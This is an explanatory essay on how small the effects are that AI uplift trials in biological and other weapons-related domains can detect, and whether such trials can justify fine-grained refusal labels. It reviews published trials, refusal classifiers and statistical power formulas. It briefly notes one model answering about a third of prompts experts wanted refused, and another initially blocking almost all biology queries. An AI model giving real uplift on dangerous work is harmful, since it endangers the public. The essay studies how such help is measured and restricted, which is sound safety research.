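# Statistical power in AI uplift trials and how finely they can support refusal labels

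## What does an uplift trial measure, and what does a refusal label need?

An uplift trial is an experiment that measures uplift, the change that access to an AI system causes in what people can accomplish. Researchers give some participants an AI system and others only the internet, set everyone the same tasks, and compare the two groups' results. The trials relevant here concern dangerous work, mostly biological. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use harmless substitute tasks.

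AI developers also have to decide which requests their models should refuse. A refusal label records such a decision by marking a category of requests, a single prompt or a single response as something a model should or should not provide. Trials seem a natural source of evidence for labels, because a model should refuse to give an answer that lets people do something dangerous they could not manage with a search engine, and there is little reason to withhold other answers. But trials enrol few people and developers need many labels, so how well trials can support labels depends on how small an effect they can detect and what exactly produced that effect.

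### The parts of a trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe a trial with all the standard parts. They recruited adults around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant laboratory techniques. The participants spent eight weeks working alone on five laboratory tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

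An independent statistician randomly assigned each person to one of two groups, or arms. People in the first arm could use the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. People in the second arm could use only the internet. Firewalls blocked every known AI tool, including search engines' AI summaries. Participants could read discussion forums but not post questions.

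The endpoint is the outcome on which researchers compare the arms. The main endpoint in this trial was finishing three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The staff who judged the samples did not know which arm each came from, but the participants knew whether they had a chatbot.

Random assignment is the main reason a difference in success rates can be attributed to the AI. If people chose their own arm, those who were more motivated or technically minded might choose the AI more often, and a higher success rate there could reflect who they were. With random assignment, the arms differ at the start only by chance, and statisticians can estimate how large those differences are likely to be.

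Other researchers use the same basic design but measure a different outcome. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had non-experts write attack plans in four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN). Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used a model. Some participants wrote a plan with the model from the start, while others first wrote one unaided and then revised it with the model's help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a 2026 study, instead tested novices on the questions and computer tasks from eight existing benchmarks. All of these outcomes are proxies, and success on them may not carry over to real-world tasks.

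### Why the comparison is with the internet

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful capability uplift as the gain beyond what conventional tools already allow, and says that participants working without AI should have web search and documentation. If they had no tools, the measured uplift would include help that people can already get from Wikipedia. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of dangerous capabilities, quotes a similar definition, with "status quo tools" such as internet search as the baseline. This baseline also suits decisions about refusal, because a person whose request a chatbot refuses can still search the web.

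*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting senses of "uplift". OpenAI, for example, occasionally uses the word for a gain in *model* performance from one version to the next, which is a different quantity that involves no human participants. An uplift trial can also find that AI access made no difference or made people perform worse, even though the word suggests an improvement.

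### One result, three numbers

Suppose 20 of 100 people in a trial's internet arm finish a task, compared with 40 of 100 in the AI arm. There are three common ways to express the effect.

The difference in success rates is 40% minus 20%, or 20 percentage points, so twenty more people succeed for every hundred who get the AI. The risk ratio is 40% divided by 20%, or 2.0. The name comes from medical statistics, and "risk" here means the chance of success. The odds ratio compares odds, which are successes per failure. The odds are 40 to 60 (about 0.67) in the AI arm and 20 to 80 (0.25) in the internet arm, so the odds ratio is about 2.67.

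An odds ratio of 2.67 is easily misread as "2.67 times as likely to succeed", which overstates this result by a third because the risk ratio is 2.0. The two ratios are closer when success is rare. If the AI raised success from 1% to 2%, the risk ratio would still be 2.0 and the odds ratio would be about 2.02, but the difference would be only one percentage point. Readers therefore need the success rate without AI to interpret a claim that AI "doubles" success.

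Vaccaro and colleagues prefer a ratio, performance with AI divided by performance without it, because it can be compared across tasks scored on different scales. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign of a wholly new capability. But even if, say, one person in fifty could succeed unaided, a small trial may not include any of them.

### Telling an effect from luck

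A gap between success rates of 20% and 40% is stronger evidence in a larger trial. With 20 people in each arm, those rates mean 4 successes against 8, and if the AI had no effect, chance would still produce a gap that large in about three trials out of ten. With 100 people in each arm, chance would do so in about three trials out of a thousand. Researchers call a result statistically significant when this probability falls below a threshold fixed beforehand, conventionally 5%.

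A confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated trials. In the larger made-up trial, it runs from roughly 8 to 32 points. In the smaller one, it runs from about 8 points worse with AI to 48 points better, so it rules out very few of the effects people might have expected before the trial.

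Power is the probability that a trial yields a significant result when a true effect of a given size exists. It depends partly on that size and on the success rate without AI. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the LLM arm to finish the core tasks, and chose about 75 people per arm for 90% power. Outside forecasters expected lower rates, but far fewer people finished than even they had predicted. The trial enrolled as many people as planned, but the researchers later calculated that, at the internet arm's actual success rate, it had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2.

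The minimum detectable effect (MDE) is the smallest true effect that a trial would detect with a chosen power, usually 80%. A trial with an MDE of 20 points will sometimes detect a 10-point effect but will miss it more often than not, so a null result from such a trial is only weak evidence against a 10-point effect.

Researchers disagree about how strict the statistical standards should be. Vaccaro and colleagues want 95% power at the usual 5% significance threshold because they consider overlooking a dangerous model worse than a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of 0.5% for new claims, because false positives in a young field set bad precedents. These aims conflict when the number of participants is fixed, because a stricter threshold makes a trial more likely to miss a real effect.

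*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues against seeking statistical power or testing hypotheses at all. After trying its protocol with volunteers, the team came to think that an uplift study should describe how AI changes the way people work, since regulators and designers don't currently face a go/no-go decision that needs one unambiguous answer. This is a fair argument for collecting richer data, but it applies less to refusal labels, because a label is a go/no-go decision that a developer has to make for every category.

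### Where refusal labels come from today

Refusal labels take effect in two places, one of which is the training of the model itself. OpenAI writes policies, trains its models to follow them, and then checks responses against them. The main safety score in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the share of responses that those policies do not disallow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public framework for model behaviour, has a very broad top-level red line against using its models to create "cyber, biological or nuclear weapons", with no finer division at that level.

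The other place is a filter around the model. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes monitors that watch for suspicious biological activity and block responses that look unsafe. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect requests or outputs on restricted subjects, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how labels get into one. Claude Fable 5's classifier has a "constitution", a set of rules that separate restricted from allowed content. Staff rewrote the rules to exempt benign uses, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier on it. When the classifier detects restricted content, a less capable model takes over the request.

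Refusal schemes vary in how finely they divide requests. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* divided blocked cybersecurity work into two categories: prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that also has legitimate defensive uses. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, is much finer. It sorts biology into three risk sets, splits each set into themes and each theme into categories, and labels 542 individual prompts. Under its labels, models should refuse 249 prompts from general users as potentially catastrophic. Another 149 concern research open to misuse, which models should withhold from the public but may give to verified researchers. Models should always answer the remaining 144. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts by hand, and each prompt had to pass three rounds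 of review and be approved by consensus.

Developers already test their models against these labels. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Beam's refusal rates as 62.9% on the catastrophic set and 67.3% on the dual-use set, and says the model responded as expected to 97.2% of the benign prompts. So Beam complied with roughly a third of the requests that the specialists wanted refused. An agreement score doesn't measure whether those answers would have helped anyone.

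No one has published reasoning that leads from an estimated trial effect to a category in either scheme. Where the makers have explained how they drew their lines, they credit expert judgement, which trial results may well have influenced. Marshall and colleagues built their taxonomy by "manual curation". They discuss Hong and colleagues' trial results, but they call uplift studies "expensive, slow, and ethically constrained" and treat them as a complement to refusal benchmarks. Anthropic cites uplift as the reason for having strong biology safeguards on Fable 5 at all, but names no trial as the source of any particular rule.

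In the published record, uplift trials inform decisions about whole models. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists two biological uplift trials among the evaluations under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities. In the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judges chemical and biological risk against two thresholds, one for help with known kinds of weapon and one for help with novel kinds. Gupta and colleagues come closer to supporting labels because their results distinguish between domains, although a domain is still very broad for a label. They confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain, and they report that their findings informed decisions about mitigations.

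### The ladder of grain

Grain means how narrow the subject of a label or test is. It has seven levels, from broad to narrow, and different people now work at different levels.

| Rung | Example | Present use |
|---|---|---|
| AI access as a whole | LLMs plus internet, against internet alone | Random assignment by Hong and colleagues |
| Domain | Biological, radiological | Uplift findings of Gupta and colleagues |
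| Topic | Virology, toxicology | Classifier rules at Anthropic |
| Task | Cell culture, molecular cloning | Endpoints of Hong and colleagues |
| Step | One stage within a cloning task | Progress records of Hong and colleagues |
| Prompt | One question about cloning | Labels by Marshall and colleagues |
| Response | One answer to that question | Output monitors at OpenAI |

The same trial appears on three rungs, which can mislead, because Hong and colleagues recorded outcomes by task and by step but randomised only at the top rung. Their step-level records can show how far people got with and without LLMs, but not which of the LLMs' answers were responsible. Participants in the LLM arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day and attended around 37 sessions, so each person's single random assignment covered roughly 850 prompts on whatever topics they chose to raise. *Principles and Guidelines for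 Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* similarly proposes that a well-scoped finding should say that assignment to an "AI access condition" caused a certain change in an outcome, which attributes the change to access and not to any particular answer.

A refusal label instead needs the marginal effect of refusal, which is the change in users' success when a developer withholds one category of answer and leaves everything else available. This effect can be anything from zero to the whole uplift. A label also needs an estimate of what legitimate users lose, which a trial of dangerous tasks isn't designed to measure. When Anthropic at first blocked almost all biology queries on Fable 5, complaints from legitimate users were easy to foresee, and it later cut the number of diverted requests by about 85%.

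In the made-up trial, 20% of participants succeeded with the internet and 40% with AI. If the AI's help falls into ten topics, that uplift could arise in different ways. One topic may be a bottleneck that supplies all of it, so that refusing that topic alone would bring success back down to 20%. Each topic may instead contribute two points. The topics could also be substitutes, so that refusing any single one changes nothing because users can rely on the other nine, while refusing all ten removes the full 20 points. These cases call for quite different labels, but the trial result is the same in all three. Ten thousand participants would give a precise estimate of the total uplift but wouldn't help distinguish the cases, because no participant had AI help with only some of the topics.

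## How large have uplift trials been, and what did they find?

Researchers have only a rough idea even of total uplift, the one quantity their trials measure directly. The smallest public trial had ten participants, and the largest had a little over 500, spread across four domains. People with AI usually did somewhat better than people without it, but the trials were often so small that chance could explain the difference.

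In most trials, graders score something that participants wrote, such as an attack plan or answers to questions. This is cheaper and safer than putting novices in a laboratory, but it leaves out the hands-on part of the work.

### Plans on paper

The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published one of the first trials with a control group in 2024. It randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and an LLM. According to Gupta and colleagues, RAND found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. If LLM access had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one observed would still occur about 64% of the time (p = 0.64).

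The trial is weak evidence that LLMs didn't help. Each team produced one plan, so the comparison has at most 15 results, regardless of team size. The LLMs dated from the summer of 2023 and had their safeguards on, so participants had to contend with refusals. The trial therefore tested what an early chatbot would give a would-be attacker, which may be much less than the underlying model could provide.

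OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, also published in 2024, had 100 participants: 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken some biology. Half of each group had only the internet and half also had GPT-4, so each of the four arms had 25 people. The biologists with GPT-4 used a research version that would answer sensitive questions. Everyone attempted five written tasks about stages in creating a biological threat, and graders marked the answers out of ten. Average accuracy scores were higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. Average completeness scores were also higher, by 0.82 and 0.41 points. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of tests.

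The biologists seem to have gained more than the students, but with 25 people per arm, the estimate of each gain is imprecise, and the estimate of the difference between them is even less precise. A real difference would matter a great deal for deciding whom to worry about.

Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran a much larger planning trial. They invited over 7,000 people and report 527 participants, although the group sizes they list add up to 531. They split participants into four domains with three groups in each, so each group had 35 to 49 people. To measure how much AI helped people write a plan from scratch, they compared one AI-assisted group with the two groups that had started without AI. In most domains, this meant comparing roughly 45 plans with 90.

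To count as "material uplift", a gain on some measure had to be statistically significant, cover at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appear both when people wrote plans from scratch and when they revised existing ones. Only the radiological domain passed. In the chemical domain, the model helped people improve the operational side of existing plans but not the technical side. In at least one domain, the results for new and revised plans were both significant but in opposite directions. "No material uplift" in biology therefore means that the results failed a strict joint test, and a smaller or less consistent effect could still exist.

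The graders also estimated how likely each AI-assisted plan was to succeed. Their lowest average estimate for delivering a weapon was 23% in the radiological domain and 7% in the biological one. Nobody can check these estimates by carrying out the plans. The developers still acted on the radiological result by training the model against the kinds of help that had produced the uplift and updating its content filter. When they tested again, the new version no longer crossed the thresholds.

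McCaslin and colleagues interviewed people who had run uplift studies, and many considered the written plans produced in planning tasks a highly dubious stand-in for a real threat.

### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic has published a series of trials in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In an early one, for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, participants were asked to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon. The control group had only online resources of the kind available in 2023, which excluded AI-written material. Participants with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group.

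Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter protections, known as AI Safety Level 3, and called this a precaution. After its evaluations, it could no longer rule out that the model could help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. Quite imprecise evidence can be enough for this kind of decision, because the developer only has to conclude that a large effect is still possible. A refusal label for one category among many requires much more precise evidence.

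Later in 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 with doctoral-level biologists on a written virus-reconstruction task. Those with the model scored 1.97 times as high as those with the internet alone. The participants and the task both differed from those in the Opus 4 trial, so the lower ratio doesn't show that Opus 4.5 was less helpful. Biologists also know more to begin with, which leaves less room for a large ratio.

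For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic ran one trial on virology protocols and another on catastrophic biological scenarios. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial online summary of that part of the system card, participants in the virology trial averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5. No one produced a complete protocol.

These figures compare models with each other, so they don't measure uplift over using the internet alone. Surprisingly, people using Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than people using its predecessor. The averages alone can't show whether Opus 4.6 was less helpful or the people who used it were less skilled or less lucky.

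Anthropic ran two more trials for Mythos 5, with the model's safeguards removed. In one, ten chemists with doctorates worked separately on designing a novel chemical agent, seven with the model and three with only the internet. Outside experts graded the results. Anthropic calls the uplift over the control group "significant" and elsewhere describes it as clustering at "moderate", but gives no effect size, interval or statistical test. With only three chemists in the control group, one unusually good or bad performer could change the comparison considerably.

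The other trial had five teams, each made up of a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced LLM user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, with the least in acquisition and production. Close examination found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic describes no internet-only teams in this trial, so the reported uplift is the teams' own estimate of how much the model helped. Such estimates can help show where people felt they needed the model, but they can't replace a comparison with people who didn't have it.

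Anthropic's strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might replace rare expertise came from a different exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an LLM expert, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility. This suggests that the model made up for missing expertise, but every pair had the model, so nobody knows how large the gap between specialists and generalists would have been without it. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without the model.

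Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a repeat of the exercise with five pairs. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart, and the best generalist pair outscored one of the specialist pairs on every measure. The model had also changed, but with two or three pairs on each side, I'd expect the order to change fairly often by chance.

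The 5.1 card doesn't compare people with the model to people without it. Anthropic says in it that it may omit uplift trials for models that don't push the frontier, because the results probably wouldn't change its assessment. Anthropic relied on experts who tried to get dangerous help from the model and then rated the uplift from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0. An outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, concludes that most of Anthropic's risk judgement depends on the model's failures in this sort of expert and non-expert testing.

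### Ten novices at Los Alamos

Trials in working laboratories are rarer. Hong and colleagues found only a few earlier ones, and each either had ten or fewer participants or was brief.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a pilot uplift trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. The team randomly assigned five to use the internet alone and five to use the internet and ChatGPT o1. The work took three days, and each day's stage depended on the one before.

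On the first attempt, 3 of the 5 people with ChatGPT finished, compared with 1 of the 5 without it. Most of the difference came on the second day, when 3 of 5 people succeeded with ChatGPT and 1 of 4 succeeded without it. By the third day the control group had only one person left, so the pilot gave almost no evidence on whether ChatGPT helped with the last stage.

If ChatGPT had made no difference, chance would still have produced a gap of two or more people about half the time. The team says the study was too small for statistically significant results. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the control group had more than the internet to rely on. Participants could try a second time, but the published counts for the control group are inconsistent, with one person finishing on the first attempt and one more on the second but a total of three.

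The team's observations are the more useful part of the pilot. Early volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and audio, and it kept telling them to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. ChatGPT o1 seemed to fix this, but its long answers slowed people down. How much a model helps in a laboratory evidently depends on details that a test of its biological knowledge would not measure.

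### Eight weeks at Active Site

Hong and colleagues' trial, run by the research organisation Active Site, is the largest public trial of novices in a laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, attended four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, with 77 in the LLM arm and 76 in the internet arm. Everyone had four hours of training in using LLMs before random assignment, so the training couldn't explain a difference between the arms.

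Participants received goals but no instructions, and they could attempt each task as often as they liked. The LLMs' safety classifiers were off, so the trial tested what mid-2025 models could do for novices without those filters. This is the right starting point for asking what refusals might prevent.

| Outcome | LLM arm | Internet arm | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence of three tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
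| Micropipetting | 63 (81.8%) | 59 (77.6%) | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Cell culture | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Molecular cloning | 12 (15.6%) | 14 (18.4%) | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Virus production | 14 (18.2%) | 9 (11.8%) | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| RNA quantification | 8 (10.4%) | 5 (6.6%) | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

Nine people in the whole trial completed the core sequence of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, far fewer than the planners had expected. The risk ratio was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with both a large reduction in success and more than a doubling.

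The LLM arm did better on four of the five individual tasks, but every interval in the table includes zero. Cell culture came closest to significance, with a p-value of 0.059. Hong and colleagues had decided in advance to test only for improvement. Testing for harm as well would have roughly doubled the p-value.

Some of their other analyses favour the LLMs more clearly. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of the LLM arm succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of the internet arm, a significant difference. But AI access may affect who keeps coming, so selecting people by attendance can undo some of the balance that random assignment creates. The LLM arm also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the LLM arm had a higher completion rate than the internet arm on 21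 of them.

These results suggest that LLMs helped novices get started and get further, without helping many more of them finish. That could still matter for safety, since someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen. But the trial didn't test this, and the step-by-step analysis was exploratory.

The records also suggest that the benefit varied between tasks because participants could get usable step-by-step instructions from the models for cell culture, but often got incorrect sequences and reagents for molecular cloning. People in the LLM arm requested materials sooner than those in the internet arm but requested the correct ones at about the same rate. Both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. During the trial, LLM users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people in the internet arm became more convinced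 that LLMs would have helped.

Heavy users of the LLMs were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. This doesn't show that the models were useless, because people who are struggling may ask more questions. The same problem arises whenever researchers try to infer the value of particular answers from who chose to ask for them.

The task results are also less separate than they look in the table. Participants chose which tasks to work on, and they had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. Some of the 6.3-point difference in virus production could therefore come from help with cell culture. The comparison still estimates how LLM access affected the chance of producing virus, but it can't show that answers about virus production caused the difference. A developer who used it to label virus production as a topic could restrict the wrong answers.

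### What the published reports leave out

McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts to develop their reporting standard, STREAM. Its 28 criteria apply to benchmarks, in which the model answers questions by itself. They cover, for example, the exact model version, the uncertainty of the results and what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

McCaslin and colleagues offer only provisional advice on uplift trials, in an appendix. They ask researchers to report how they chose the task and recruited participants, how they define "novice", which models participants used, whether safeguards were on, and how much AI training participants had. They also ask researchers to describe how they kept the control group from using AI and to explain what the trial did and didn't have enough power to show.

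Hong and colleagues follow nearly all of this advice. They report that four people in the internet arm admitted to occasional AI use, and that excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Gupta and colleagues explain their recruitment and thresholds in detail but identify the model only as a pre-release frontier model. For the Mythos 5 trials, Anthropic gives the number of participants, their qualifications and the state of the safeguards. The main omissions are the effect size and its interval, so readers can't tell how large the "moderate" uplift was or how precisely it was estimated.

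McCaslin and colleagues accept that some details could help an attacker. They suggest that developers give those details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from it. This is sensible for task materials and transcripts, but it's hard to see how publishing an average score and its interval would be dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues also cite Anthropic's trial for Opus 4 as valuable evidence that may be less useful if outsiders can't examine the methods.

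Their standard also asks developers to say which results would change their conclusion and whether they recorded this beforehand. In one invented example, an uplift of at least 30 percentage points among novices counts towards a higher risk rating. Such a threshold makes a trial much easier to interpret because readers can check whether the interval lies above, below or across it.

### The trials side by side

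The table below lists the main public trials. Of these, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by researchers at Scale AI and SecureBio, found by far the clearest uplift, although on questions and computer tasks.

| Trial | Participants | Tasks | Endpoint | Effect (95% interval, where given) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams in total | 1 attack plan | Viability of plan | No significant difference (p = 0.64) |
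| OpenAI, GPT-4, 2024 | 25 per arm among experts, 25 per arm among students | 5 written tasks | Accuracy out of 10 | +0.88 for experts, +0.25 for students |
| Anthropic, Opus 4, 2025 | Novices | 1 acquisition plan | Plan score | 2.53 times the control score |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5, 2025 | Doctoral-level biologists | 1 virology task | Protocol score | 1.97 times the control score |
| Los Alamos pilot, 2025 | 5 per arm | 1 laboratory task | Finishing on first attempt | 3 of 5 against 1 of 5 |
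| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, 2026 | Users of different models | 1 virology task | Critical failures | 4.3, against 6.6 with Opus 4.6 |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5, chemistry, 2026 | 7 with AI, 3 without | 1 design task | Expert grades | "Moderate" uplift |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5, biology, 2026 | 5 teams of three, all with AI | 1 scenario | Teams' own ratings | "Moderate-to-high" uplift |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | 35 to 49 per group in each domain | 1 attack plan per person | Expert ratings | Material uplift in 1 of 4 domains |
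| Scale AI and SecureBio, 2026 | Novices | 8 benchmarks | Accuracy | 4.16 times the control accuracy (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 77 with AI, 76 without | 5 laboratory tasks | Finishing the core sequence | −1.4 points (−9.9 to 6.9) |

The effects in the last column can't be ranked because a ratio of plan scores, a difference on a ten-point scale and a difference in completion rates measure different things. The trials also used different models and different kinds of people. In the last two rows, novices with LLMs were about four times as accurate on biology benchmarks, but those in the laboratory trial were no more likely to finish the core work. The interval for the laboratory result is wide enough to include a useful benefit, but the benchmark result can't be used as a substitute for measuring laboratory performance.

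Where the number of people per arm is public, it is usually between 5 and 50. The exception is the trial by Hong and colleagues, which had 77. Most trials gave each participant one task. OpenAI's trial and the one by Hong and colleagues each used five, and the Scale AI and SecureBio trial drew its questions and computer tasks from eight benchmarks.

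## How small an effect can a trial of this size detect?

Most of the published trials had between 5 and 50 people in each arm, and many found no significant difference. Whether that is reassuring depends on how small an effect they could have detected. The minimum detectable effect (MDE) is a rough measure of this, and it is usually large. It can be estimated from the number of people per arm and the success rate without AI. A trial with 25 people per arm can reliably detect an increase in success from 50% to 90%, but will usually miss an increase from 50% to 70%.

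### From luck to a detectable effect

Suppose a trial has 75 people per arm, and half of people can finish the task with or without AI. Across repeated trials, the observed success rate in each arm would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true success rate and n is the number of people in the arm. Here that is √(0.5 × 0.5/75), or 5.8 percentage points.

The difference between the arms varies more than either success rate does, because luck in either arm can shift it. The variances of the two arms add up, which gives the standard error of the difference:

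standard error = √(2p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error in this trial is 8.2 points. Researchers usually call a difference significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, because luck alone produces a difference that large in only one trial in twenty. The observed gap therefore has to be at least about 16 points to be significant.

A true effect of 16 points would still be too small to detect reliably. The observed gap would fall below the true one about half the time, so power would be only 50%. For 80% power, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, since 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. Adding 1.96 and 0.84 gives 2.8, the same figure that Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, give for 80% power. So:

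MDE ≈ 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

With 75 people per arm, that is 2.8 × 8.2, or about 23 points.

Many uplift trials grade a plan or a protocol instead of recording success or failure. The same reasoning applies, with the standard deviation of scores within an arm, σ, in place of √(p(1 − p)):

MDE ≈ 2.8 × σ × √(2/n)

This is a special case of the general formula in J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a research centre that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes. The general formula also covers arms of unequal size and uses slightly larger numbers than 1.96 and 0.84 when the sample is small.

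| People per arm | MDE for success, starting from 50% | MDE for scores, in standard deviations | Trial of about this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89 points (impossible) | 1.8 | Los Alamos pilot |
| 10 | 63 points (impossible) | 1.3 | None |
| 25 | 40 points | 0.8 | OpenAI, GPT-4 |
| 50 | 28 points | 0.6 | Gupta and colleagues (35 to 49 per group) |
| 75 | 23 points | 0.5 | Hong and colleagues |
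| 150 | 16 points | 0.3 | None |
| 500 | 9 points | 0.2 | None |

The minimum detectable effect (MDE) shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people. Detecting a 5-point effect from a base of 50% would take about 1,570 people per arm, or roughly twenty times as many as Hong and colleagues enrolled.

The column for scores agrees well with the calculation in *Bloom* (2025), a study of an LLM-based tool for changing people's behaviour. *Bloom* had 54 participants and reports an MDE of 0.78 standard deviations between two equal groups, while the formula above gives 0.76. Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.8 standard deviations large, so a trial with 25 people per arm can reliably detect only large effects.

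OpenAI's GPT-4 trial had arms of that size. If we guess that its scores out of ten had a standard deviation of two points, the MDE was about 1.6 points, nearly twice the larger of its two accuracy gains. Anthropic's chemistry trial for Mythos 5 had seven people in one arm and three in the other, which gives an MDE of about 2.2 standard deviations. With an effect that large, the average chemist with the model would outscore almost 99% of chemists without it.

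Gupta and colleagues had more people but set a stricter test, requiring an estimated effect of at least a tenth of the scoring scale. Comparing 45 AI-assisted plans with 90 unaided ones gives a minimum detectable effect of about half a standard deviation. Even in a very large trial, an AI system whose true effect was exactly a tenth of the scale would fail about half the time, because the estimate would fall just below that threshold as often as just above it.

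Stricter statistical standards raise the MDE. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.5% for new claims, which replaces 1.96 with 2.81. Vaccaro and colleagues' preferred power of 95% replaces 0.84 with 1.64. With 75 people per arm, either change raises the MDE from 23 points to about 30, and both together raise it to 36. A one-sided test for improvement lowers the MDE from 23 points to about 20, but it cannot show that AI made people perform worse.

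### Five people per arm

The formula treats the possible results as a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when each arm has only five or ten people. With a base success rate of 50%, it gives a minimum detectable effect of 89 points for five people per arm and 63 points for ten, although success can't rise by more than 50 points from that base.

Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation by counting every way the successes could have fallen between the arms. Suppose a trial has five people per arm and four people succeed, all of them with AI. There are 210 ways to choose which four of the ten people succeed, and in five of them all four are in the AI arm. If the AI made no difference, the chance of this result would be 5 in 210, or 2.4%. The opposite result, with all four successes in the control arm, would be equally likely, so the two-sided p-value is 4.8%, just low enough to be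 significant.

In a trial of this size, the gap must be at least four successes to reach two-sided significance at the 5% level. A gap of three is too small, because three successes against none gives a p-value of 17%, as does five against two, and four against one gives 21%.

In the Los Alamos pilot, three of five novices with ChatGPT succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of five without it. If the true success rates were 60% and 20%, a trial of that size would have about a 14% chance of a significant result. Even if an AI system raised success from 50% to 100%, the chance of a significant result would be only 19% with five people per arm and 62% with ten.

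A trial with five people per arm and a success-or-failure endpoint is likely to give a non-significant result almost regardless of what the AI can do. Small trials can still be useful for testing a protocol or finding where people get stuck.

### How Active Site lost its power

Hong and colleagues designed their laboratory trial at Active Site to have high statistical power. They simulated the three core tasks, assuming success rates of 53% in the internet arm and 58% in the LLM arm for cell culture, 58.5% and 85.5% for molecular cloning, and 42% and 63% for virus production. They also assumed that people who succeeded at cell culture would be more likely to succeed at virus production. Under these assumptions, 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the LLM arm would finish all three tasks.

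They planned a one-sided test at the 5% level, which has a critical value of 1.645. Power of 90% adds another 1.28, for a total of 2.93 standard errors. When the two success rates differ, the standard error has to use both:

√((0.188 × 0.812 + 0.404 × 0.596)/75) = 7.2 points

Multiplying 7.2 by 2.93 gives 21.2 points, just under the planned difference of 21.6, so about 75 people per arm were enough to detect that difference if the assumptions held.

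The assumption about cell culture was close, but far fewer people than expected succeeded at cloning and virus production, so 6.6% of the internet arm finished the core sequence. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% would finish without LLMs and 27% with them. If those predictions had been right, the trial would have had about 76% power by the same method.

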